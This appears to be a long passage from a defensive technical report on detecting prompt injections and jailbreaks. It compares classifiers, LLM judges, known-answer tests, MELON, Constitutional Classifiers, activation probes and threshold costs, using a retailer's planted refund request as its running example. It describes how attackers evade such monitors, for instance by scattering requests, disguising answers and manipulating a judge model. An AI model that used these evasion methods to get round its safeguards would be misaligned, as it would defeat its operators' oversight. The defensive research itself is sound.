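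A related detector in prompt-shield looks for changes in writing style that suggest a second author. It splits a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features in each, such as average word length and the share of capitals. It flags the document if two neighbouring windows differ too much. It does not assess documents shorter than 100 tokens, because the measurements become unreliable.

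The library's rules alone caught 24 of the 30 attacks in a test set that Munirathinam had built knowing what the detector measured. With this detector added, the library caught all 30. The planted passages in that set were often in capitals. On the 50 business documents, where the planted requests had the same tone as the rest of the text, the style detector on its own caught none of the 30 attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. It would very likely miss the toaster letter for the same reason.

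### Similarity to stored attacks

An operator who has collected past attacks can look for new inputs with a similar meaning. The software turns each stored attack into an embedding, then does the same with the new input and compares the two lists of numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software flags the input if its nearest neighbours in the store are too similar. This costs one run of the embedding model for each input and a quick search of the store. It can catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, but it has nothing to compare with a new kind of attack.

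GuardrailAgent works this way against jailbreaks. It compares each prompt with its three closest matches among stored jailbreaks. If the matches are not close enough, a language model checks the prompt against summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers. Chang and colleagues report that the two steps together flagged 91 to 93 per cent of jailbreaks aimed at three older models. The rate was 70 to 91 per cent for attacks that a program had rewritten for each target with two well-known methods, even counting attacks that GuardrailAgent caught only from the model's reply. The figures don't show how much the stored examples and the summaries each contributed.

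When GuardrailAgent misses a prompt but detects the harmful reply, it adds the prompt to the store. When it started with an empty store, its detection rate rose from 3 to 80 per cent after an average of 90 hostile prompts. This method will probably work less well against injections, because an injected refund request means much the same as a genuine one.

Attacks are also harder to detect in long inputs. An embedding of the whole toaster letter mostly reflects its main subject, which is delivery, and the planted sentence hardly changes it. If the software embeds each sentence separately, the request to waive a return may land near a stored attack, but the software must then make dozens of comparisons per letter. The kettle message lies close to thousands of ordinary refund requests, so keeping a sample of these for comparison would help the software clear it.

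Embeddings can also serve as input to a small classifier. Liu and colleagues trained one on 500 clean news sentences and 500 with planted instructions, but it partly learned what news looks like. It raised no false alarms on other sentences from the same news collection, yet flagged 73 per cent of harmless texts in a collection of social-media posts used in hate-speech research. It also missed about a quarter to a third of one type of optimised attack.

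### Small fine-tuned classifiers

Prompt Guard, PIGuard and a detector from the security company Protect AI are classifiers made through similar fine-tuning procedures, in which an already trained language model is trained further on a narrow task.

1. The developers collect texts and label each one as an attack or harmless. The attacks typically come from public collections, from researchers, and from other models that write variations.
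2. They take a small model that has already learned general language and have it output a probability p that a text is an attack.
3. They adjust the model to reduce the loss −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. A confident wrong answer costs the most.
4. In use, the software flags an input if p reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen.

These classifiers need little compute. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, while the language model that Liu and colleagues use as a detector has about 7 billion. A classifier can recognise paraphrases that a phrase rule misses, because it was trained on many wordings of the same request.

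Small classifiers accept a limited number of tokens at once, often 512, or roughly a page of English. If the software passes on a ten-page attachment unchanged, the classifier may score only the first page. The software therefore has to cut long texts into overlapping pieces, score each, and keep the highest score. Each additional piece requires more computation and adds another chance of a false alarm.

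Results on fixed test sets depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the training data. Munirathinam cites a classifier, PromptSentinel-X, that reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on 465 texts from the same collection as its training data. Liu and colleagues tested an early version of Prompt Guard on seven language datasets it had not been designed for, including text messages, film reviews and pairs of sentences. It detected every attack of one optimised type, but this meant little because it also flagged 60 to 100 per cent of the harmless texts.

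Classifiers can be just as disruptive in an agent. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier built on DeBERTa, the family of small language models that Protect AI also used. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks in simulated banking, chat, travel and office software. With no attack present, the classifier raised false alarms on 62 per cent of the tasks, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80 to 38 per cent.

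One cause of such alarms is that classifiers learn to associate certain words with attacks. PIGuard is a classifier trained to avoid this mistake, and NotInject is a dataset for testing whether a classifier makes it. A poorly trained classifier fails on text like the kettle message, which contains a request to ignore something. Whether a classifier catches the toaster letter depends on whether its training data contained polite requests inside business letters. The retailer can only find out by testing the classifier on its own attachments.

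### A language model as judge

A general language model can detect injections without being trained for the task. The software sends it the suspect text with a description of what counts as an injection and asks for a yes or no answer. Unlike a small classifier, the model can also use an explanation of the situation. The retailer could explain that customers may ask for refunds in the chat, but that attachments should never contain instructions for the assistant to issue one. A capable model could well then pass the kettle message and flag the toaster letter.

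Judges vary widely in quality. Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, whether each text in their seven datasets contained injected instructions. It answered yes for 89 to 100 per cent of the harmless texts. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a far more capable model from 2024, for the same task, and it raised no false alarms on the 97 AgentDojo tasks. It was less good at catching attacks. Their software stopped the agent whenever the judge raised an alarm, so the agent could complete a task under attack only if the judge missed the planted text. The agent completed about 21 per cent of these tasks, so the judge missed at least that share of the attacks.

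Attackers reached their goal in only 1.3 per cent of those runs, compared with 16 per cent without a defence, because many of the injections that got past the judge also failed against the agent. The two tests used different models and different texts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model, although newer models may well be better judges.

Unlike a phrase rule, a judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it receives its instructions and the suspect text in one sequence, just as the assistant does. In the toaster letter, the attacker could add a sentence meant to influence the judge's verdict. The risk is greater when the judge and the assistant are the same model, since text that misleads one is then likely to mislead the other.

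The operator can limit the harm from text that manipulates the judge model. If the judge has no tools, the worst it can do is return a wrong verdict. If the software accepts only two exact answers and treats any other output as suspicious, it will also catch cases where the judge starts carrying out the request in the text instead of assessing it. Neither measure helps when the text causes the judge to answer "harmless".

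A judge requires a full call to a language model for each input it checks, and the customer usually has to wait for the result. The retailer would pay for 100,000 extra calls a day if it used a judge on every input.

### Known-answer tests

The known-answer test uses the judge's weakness as its signal. The software gives a detector model a random string, such as seven letters, and tells it to repeat the string while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text. If the string appears in the output, the detector model was able to ignore the text. If it does not appear, the software assumes that the model followed an instruction in the text and flags the input. With k for the secret string, s for the instruction to repeat it, x for the suspect text and g for the detector model, the rule is

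flag x if k ∉ g(s + x).

The attacker may know that the test exists but cannot know the string, because the software chooses it at random.

The test already works fairly well with an ordinary model as the detector. On the seven datasets, Liu and colleagues measured false positive rates of up to 10 per cent, and the model missed up to 21 per cent of one type of optimised attack. Their own version, DataSentinel, fine-tunes the detector to follow injected instructions more readily, which would make it a poor assistant but helps it detect attacks.

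The training alternates between a simulated attacker and the detector. Let f be the assistant's model, t its instructions, y the output the attacker wants, and ℓ(a, b) a loss that is small when output b is close to a. The simulated attacker searches for a planted text x′ that maximises

−ℓ(k, g(s + x′)) − α ℓ(y, f(t + x′)).

The first term rewards a text that leaves the detector able to repeat the secret, and the second rewards one that still takes control of the assistant. The developers then adjust the detector g to minimise

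−ℓ(k, g(s + x′)) + β ℓ(k, g(s + x)),

averaged over the planted texts x′ and clean texts x. This teaches the detector to lose the secret when a text contains an instruction and to repeat it otherwise. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms, and both are 1 in the experiments. Three rounds were enough.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 700 clean texts and 35,700 with planted instructions. It wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of the clean texts in any dataset and missed at most 7 per cent of the attacks for any combination of tasks. Some of the attacks used Open-Prompt-Injection templates that contain no override phrase. DataSentinel missed none of these, while Prompt-shield's rules caught about 40 per cent of attacks made with the same templates. This is direct evidence that the ceiling on detection in Munirathinam's study comes from the phrase rules.

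Fine-tuning took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly 90 cents. Each check took 1.6 seconds, while the assistant's model took 15.3 seconds to do its task on the same hardware. If the retailer checked all 100,000 daily inputs at that speed, it would need about 44 processor-hours a day, or two processors running almost continuously. A version based on a model with one billion parameters took 0.7 seconds per check and was nearly as accurate.

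The known-answer test assumes that a harmless text contains no instructions. This holds for the film reviews and news sentences in the test, but the kettle message consists of instructions, and a detector that readily follows instructions may well answer the message and fail to repeat the secret. The retailer should therefore use the method on attachments and retrieved pages and not on what customers type, though a repair manual might still trigger a false alarm. The method suits the toaster letter much better, because the letter should contain no instructions and has one.

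DataSentinel also misses attacks that do not divert the model to a new task. If the system summarises product reviews, for example, an attacker can plant a misleading review that contains no command. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the attacker's task and the real task were both to judge the mood of a text, and attacks tailored to the detector evaded it 87 per cent of the time.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that DataSentinel flagged only 38.3 per cent of the queries in LeakBench, a collection of attempts to make a system reveal its hidden instructions. Liu and colleagues had found that DataSentinel caught every attack of one such type. Many LeakBench queries simply ask for the hidden text without visibly trying to hijack the model, so a detector trained to find hijacking can classify them as normal questions.

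### Running the task twice

The most compute-intensive method in this section examines the agent's next action. That action normally depends on the user's request, but after a successful injection it depends mostly on the planted text. MELON, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, tests for this by removing the user's request and checking whether the agent would still take the same action.

1. The agent works on the user's task as usual. When it proposes a tool call, such as a refund, the software holds the call back.
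2. The software starts a second run with the same material from tools, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. This asks the model to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It stores every tool call that the second run proposes at any step, because a planted command may take effect earlier when there is no real task to do first.
4. It turns the calls into short descriptions and compares their embeddings. If the held call has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any stored call, the software stops the agent.

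For the kettle message, the first run proposes a refund. The second run has neither her request nor any attachment to act on, so it proposes nothing and the refund goes ahead. For the toaster letter, the second run follows the planted sentence and proposes a refund. If the first run proposes the same refund, the software blocks it. If the first run ignores the planted sentence and only looks up the delivery date, the runs don't match and the customer gets his answer, whereas a detector that reads only the letter would have blocked him in either case.

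This works only if the software treats the attachment as outside material, separate from the customer's typed question. MELON also requires control over the agent's runs, which a company that buys a finished assistant may not have.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average share of runs in which the attacker achieved their goal (the attack success rate) from 16 to 0.24 per cent across four fixed types of attack. When no attack was present, the agent completed 68 per cent of its tasks with MELON, compared with 80 per cent without a defence. Also repeating the user's request after the outside material, a simple form of prevention, raised task completion to 76 per cent, with an attack success rate of 0.32 per cent.

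Much of the method's effectiveness comes from comparing tool calls, since two runs can word their replies differently while calling the same tool. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole replies instead, including the model's text, the success rate of the most effective of the four attacks rose from 0.95 per cent to 17 per cent.

MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably regard these requests as real security risks, but the agent will refuse to work on such a list even when the user wrote it.

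The method often misses attacks that need no tool. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got through on three models. In 73 per cent of them, the attacker only wanted to put something in the reply, such as advice to buy an expensive product. The method would also miss a fake helpline number in an answer to one of the retailer's customers. Most of the other misses occurred because the first run already had the information the attacker wanted, while the second called a tool to fetch it again.

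Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses n different neutral requests, each producing a similarity score. If harmless actions have an average score μ below the threshold θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With 100 requests, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, this limit is about 0.03 per cent. But the guarantee requires the scores to be independent, and 100 runs of the same model on the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. This version would also require 100 extra runs.

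Even the normal version roughly doubles the number of model calls, which adds considerably to the bill. It adds little delay if the two runs take place in parallel. The retailer could limit the second run to cases where the assistant is about to issue a refund after reading an attachment or a page.

Prompt-shield has a check on actions that takes far fewer resources. The operator adds a few fake tools with names that suggest powerful administrative functions and raises an alarm if the agent calls one. Munirathinam claims that such an alarm is always right, since no legitimate request needs these tools. But a confused agent might call one without any attack. In 6 per cent of the misses that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent had called a tool that did not exist. The check could also miss an attacker who only wants a refund, since that attacker has no reason to use an administrative tool.

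### Results on unfamiliar texts

Most of these figures come from the detectors' developers. Geng and colleagues ran several published detectors on the same 13 datasets, which range from short questions to long reports and code. They planted four kinds of realistic request, such as showing a phishing link or claiming that the user's subscription had expired. The "direct" attack states only the request, while the "combined" attack adds several well-known tricks. The assistant was a small open model, Qwen3-4B.

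The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, except in the last column, which shows results from a separate test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The task score combines several measures of answer quality on clean inputs, and it falls when a detector blocks harmless ones. Attention Tracker checks the model's internal attention values for signs of an injection.

| Detector | Task score without attack | Success of combined attack | Success of direct attack | Attack success on AgentDojo |
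|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 56% | 42% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.66 | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 27% | 15% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 26% | 32% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

Attention Tracker stops almost every attack, but only because it blocks most inputs, including most harmless ones. The other three detectors miss a larger share of direct attacks than of combined attacks, even though direct attacks are less effective when no detector is present. The tricks that help combined attacks control the model also make them easier to detect.

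DataSentinel performs far worse than in its original results. It still raises few false alarms on short texts, but it blocks most harmless inputs when they are long. In a task that requires finding the right passage in a long document, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.08. A small detector model may fail to retain the secret over many pages, whether or not they contain an instruction. The classifiers instead miss attacks. When the assistant had to summarise long government reports, the combined attack succeeded in 89 per cent of cases without a detector and in 83 per cent with Prompt Guard. A limit on input length could explain this.

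Prompt Guard flags far fewer harmless texts here than in the test by Liu and colleagues. The two groups may have used different versions, and Liu and colleagues counted either of its warning labels, "injection" or "jailbreak", as an alarm. Because the results differ so much, a retailer should not rely on either paper alone, but should run its own attachments and product pages through each candidate detector before buying.

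Geng and colleagues also planted false statements of fact instead of commands, to make the assistant answer a question wrongly. This worked in 81 per cent of cases both without a detector and with PIGuard, in 74 per cent with Prompt Guard and in 44 per cent with DataSentinel. If a seller lists a false helpline number as product information, the listing contains no instruction for a detector to find. The retailer can catch the false number only by checking it against its own records.

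## Screening for harmful requests with trained classifiers

An injection detector has to work out whose instructions a text contains, while a misuse detector has to judge what the request asks for. A misuse detector would therefore let the toaster letter through, because asking for a refund is harmless.

The subject of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmful. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a list of the cybersecurity requests it wants its classifiers to block in Claude Fable 5, released in June. The list has four groups. Prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use requests include breaking into a network, which criminals do and companies pay testers to do. Low-risk dual-use requests, such as finding software flaws that other tools already find, mostly help defenders. Benign requests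 include debugging and installing security updates.

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk group differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier cannot verify either from the text of a conversation. The company therefore intends to block the whole group until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

Probably the best documented misuse detectors are the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

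### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). The name comes from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The developers turn these rules into a classifier in five steps.

1. They write the rules. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted side includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.
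2. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. A second model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
4. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
5. The developers add a large pool of harmless requests from contractors and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection.

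This method lets an operator cover a new subject without first collecting real attacks. The retailer, for example, could restrict letters that imitate banks and requests for another customer's address. It would also have to write down what it permits, such as questions about whether two cleaning products are safe to use together. Otherwise the classifier might learn to flag any mention of bleach. Sharma and colleagues found that the permitted categories were essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

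The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier checked the prompt, and the output classifier checked the answer as the model produced it. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the software stopped the answer as soon as an estimate passed the threshold. Because the software cannot take back text the user has already seen, the developers gradually shifted the training from the latest estimate to the highest one so far.

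The paper's two main results come from different systems. One was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None described a method that obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be useful as a product.

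The developers built the other system for everyday use, with more permitted categories and rules that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7 per cent. In the sample of 5,000 conversations used to measure refusals, that is a net increase of only about 19. Sharma and colleagues tested this system with automated attacks, not human attackers. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme for the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak.

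Sharma and colleagues concluded that the prototype's most successful attackers had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. A language model graded each answer against a list of facts that a harmful answer would contain. These attackers reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that earned points for general technical detail.

Another report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this, so operators should test the software that acts on the classifier's results as well as the classifier.

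### Judging an answer together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) reported that further testing had exposed two gaps in this design. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking material, so that the input classifier missed it but the model pieced it together. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the prompt. The developers had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code, but when it missed one, the output classifier could not compensate because it received only the answer.

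Such disguises usually make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2 per cent correct to 32.3 per cent under one attack and to 49 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues are more concerned about the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that persistent attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

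Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens, each in the context of the whole conversation so far. The software saves its calculations for the earlier text and reuses them for each batch. Scattered requests often become detectable once the answer begins, because the model tends to reassemble them in its answer. The existing input classifier did this well without special training.

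To compare the designs, the team paid people to attack both. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight test questions, the attack obtained an answer that scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.009 per thousand), about half the rate.

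However, the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have yielded about four vulnerabilities, and chance would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five. The time the attackers needed also favours the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

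The new design cost about 50 per cent more to run than the old one, because a larger model now processed the answers as well as the prompts.

### The cost of a two-stage cascade

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange, and a more compute-intensive one only on those the first one flags. Because a first-stage flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal, the first stage can raise many false alarms without turning users away.

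Let the second stage cost 1 unit per exchange and the first stage c units, and let r be the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. The average cost per exchange is

C = c + r.

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. For 100,000 exchanges a day, that is equivalent to about 43,000 runs of the second-stage classifier.

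The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the total cost of 0.43, or 77 per cent, so an operator who wants to save more should start there. Halving the cost of the first stage would reduce the total to 0.27, while halving the share passed on would reduce it only to 0.38.

The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer model and more efficient software made the second stage three times cheaper, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula predicts a factor of 2.3 for the cascade, so its rounded inputs must leave out some of the real cost.

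A cascade can also miss more attacks than its second stage would on its own, because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95 per cent of attacks and the second flags 90 per cent of those, the cascade catches only 85.5 per cent. The team therefore chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests.

Paid attackers then found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. The comparison is not exact because the team had replaced half of the test questions and changed the rewards. None of these attackers found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. An operator who relies on a bounty programme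 therefore needs to know how skilled the participants are and what tools they use.

### A probe on the model's activations

The cheapest first stage reuses calculations that the guarded model has already made. As the model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal values, its activations, and normally discards them after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

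p_t = σ(wᵀψ_t + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The sum inside the brackets is the logit, and a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to illustrate the computation required. A probe on all its layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier based on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

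A single token can produce a high logit by accident, and one false alarm is enough to stop an answer. During training, the developers therefore averaged the logits over the last M tokens,

z̄_t = (1/M) Σₖ (wᵀψ_{t−k} + b), for k = 0, …, M − 1,

with M = 16. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. Without averaging, the odd token gives a probability of harm above 99.9 per cent. The average logit is −3.25, which gives less than 4 per cent. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the probability is 88 per cent, so sustained evidence still raises an alarm. In operation, the software uses a running average in which older tokens gradually lose weight. It then has to store only one number between tokens.

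Training presents another difficulty, because each example has one label for the whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about solvents. One moves on to a restricted chemical and the other to cleaning paintbrushes. Their labels differ, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 per cent throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. To prevent this, the developers gave the loss at each position the weight

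w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange and τ, which was 1 in the experiments, controls how unequal the weights are. A position with an average logit of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. The probe can rate the harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost to its training score, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a great deal.

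The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, excluding any by people whose attacks were in the training data. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. When the probe and both stages of the cascade had thresholds that refused 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe did better than the first stage and almost as well as the second. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

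Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less, because their outputs were more similar.

These attackers were not trying to defeat the probe, so testing it on their old attacks does not measure how well it would withstand attackers who were. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final answer. However, in Ye and colleagues' experiments on role markers, the wording around a planted command changed how the models represented its source. Harmfulness may be harder to disguise than a command's source, but an operator should test this before relying on it.

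A probe also requires access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has this access, but one that uses a model through an API usually receives only the text. A company using an API can still build a cascade from two separate classifiers or rely on its provider's probe.

### The production system and its test results

The final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The software then combines the two logits:

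z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, so it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but its results did not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic on for further screening, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

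Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

The table compares the four designs, with the computing cost of the older one set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
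| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about an eighth of the cascade's computation. The evidence that it also resists attacks better is weak, because 198,000 queries revealed one vulnerability, and at the cascade's rate they would have revealed between one and two.

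The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent with the original 2025 classifiers to 0.05 per cent. At the retailer's volume of 100,000 inputs a day, that would mean 50 refusals instead of 380. But Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts at misuse, so the false positive rate could be lower than 0.05 per cent.

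All these figures come from the company that built and sells the system, although outside organizations tested various versions. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

The classifiers also judge one conversation at a time, so they may miss a harmful task that someone splits into innocent-looking requests across several conversations.

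### Broader subjects and more false alarms

The low refusal rates apply to a narrow subject that few ordinary users ask about. Anthropic extended this kind of screening when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry in general, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building competing frontier models. When one of these classifiers flags a request, the software sends it to a less capable Claude model, so the user may still get an answer.

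Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material of little use to an attacker. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which caused more false alarms.

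Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same, and it considered the case borderline. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the reported technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block others.

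Anthropic began with a classifier that blocked almost every biology request, including questions about laboratory results and symptoms. The company then rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. The post gives no absolute rate, so the remaining 15 per cent could still be a large number of requests.

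Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic points out that researchers who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. More detailed rules can't distinguish between two people who ask for the same thing in the same words. The company therefore plans to give professional biologists access through a programme for trusted users.

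## Setting thresholds: missed attacks, false alarms and cost

Lowering the threshold at which a detector flags an input catches more attacks but also stops more harmless inputs, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once takes a better detector or more information about the input.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a small detector for web pages at two thresholds. Their published scores imply that on pages converted to Markdown, a plain text format, the looser threshold caught about 94 per cent of injections and flagged 7.4 per cent of clean pages, while the stricter one caught about 84 per cent and flagged 0.9 per cent. If these rates held for the retailer, which receives 100,000 inputs and 20 attacks a day, the stricter threshold would miss two more attacks a day and raise about 6,500 fewer false alarms.

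### How many alarms are real

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. Let π be the share of attacks in the traffic, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N inputs, the detector flags dπN attacks and f(1 − π)N harmless inputs. N cancels, which leaves

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose the retailer's detector catches 90 per cent of attacks, or 18 of the 20. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless inputs. Precision is then 18/1,018, or 1.8 per cent.

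| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 18 | 26% |
| 0.018% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

A better detection rate hardly improves precision. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, even a detector that caught all 20 attacks would have a precision of only 2 per cent. When attacks are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate and the number of attacks. The retailer's figure of 20 attacks a day is only an estimate. If the true number were 5, precision at a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent would be about 8 per cent instead of 26.

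### Blocking, review and the choice for each channel

If the software blocks every flagged input and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it turns away about 56 harmless inputs for each attack it stops. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, it turns away fewer than three. The retailer might accept that for refund requests, where a blocked customer can still reach a person, but probably not for questions about opening hours.

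Human review is limited by the cost of staff time. If an employee needs three minutes per alert, 1,018 alerts a day take 51 hours to review and 68 take about three and a half. Review pays for itself only if precision multiplied by the loss from a successful attack exceeds the cost of a review. Suppose a successful attack costs $100 and a review costs $2. At 1.8 per cent precision, the average review prevents a loss of $1.77, so the retailer loses money on it. At 26 per cent, it prevents a loss of $26. These figures overstate the savings, since some of the attacks would have failed anyway.

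Precision is also an average over all flagged inputs. Inputs just above the threshold are less likely to be attacks than those with the highest scores, and a small change in the threshold adds or removes inputs near it. A retailer deciding whether to lower the threshold should therefore look at a sample of inputs just below it.

A single threshold for all channels wastes information about where attacks are more common. Suppose attachments make up only 2,000 of the daily inputs but carry 10 of the 20 attacks. With 90 per cent detection and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector raises 9 true and 20 false alarms on attachments, a precision of 31 per cent. On everything else the same detector is close to useless, because it raises 9 true and 980 false alarms, a precision below 1 per cent.

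The retailer could therefore hold flagged attachments for review and use a much higher threshold for typed messages. Below that threshold, the software could log the score and ask for staff approval only if the assistant then proposes a refund. New product pages can wait for a check before they enter the search index, so a false alarm delays the page but no customers. Notes for the assistant's memory can have a low threshold, because losing a harmless note usually does little harm.

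Agents that read many items in one task need a detector with a lower false positive rate per item, because each item is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector flags 7.4 per cent of clean pages and the errors are independent, an agent that reads ten clean pages has a 54 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Trigger words in harmless text

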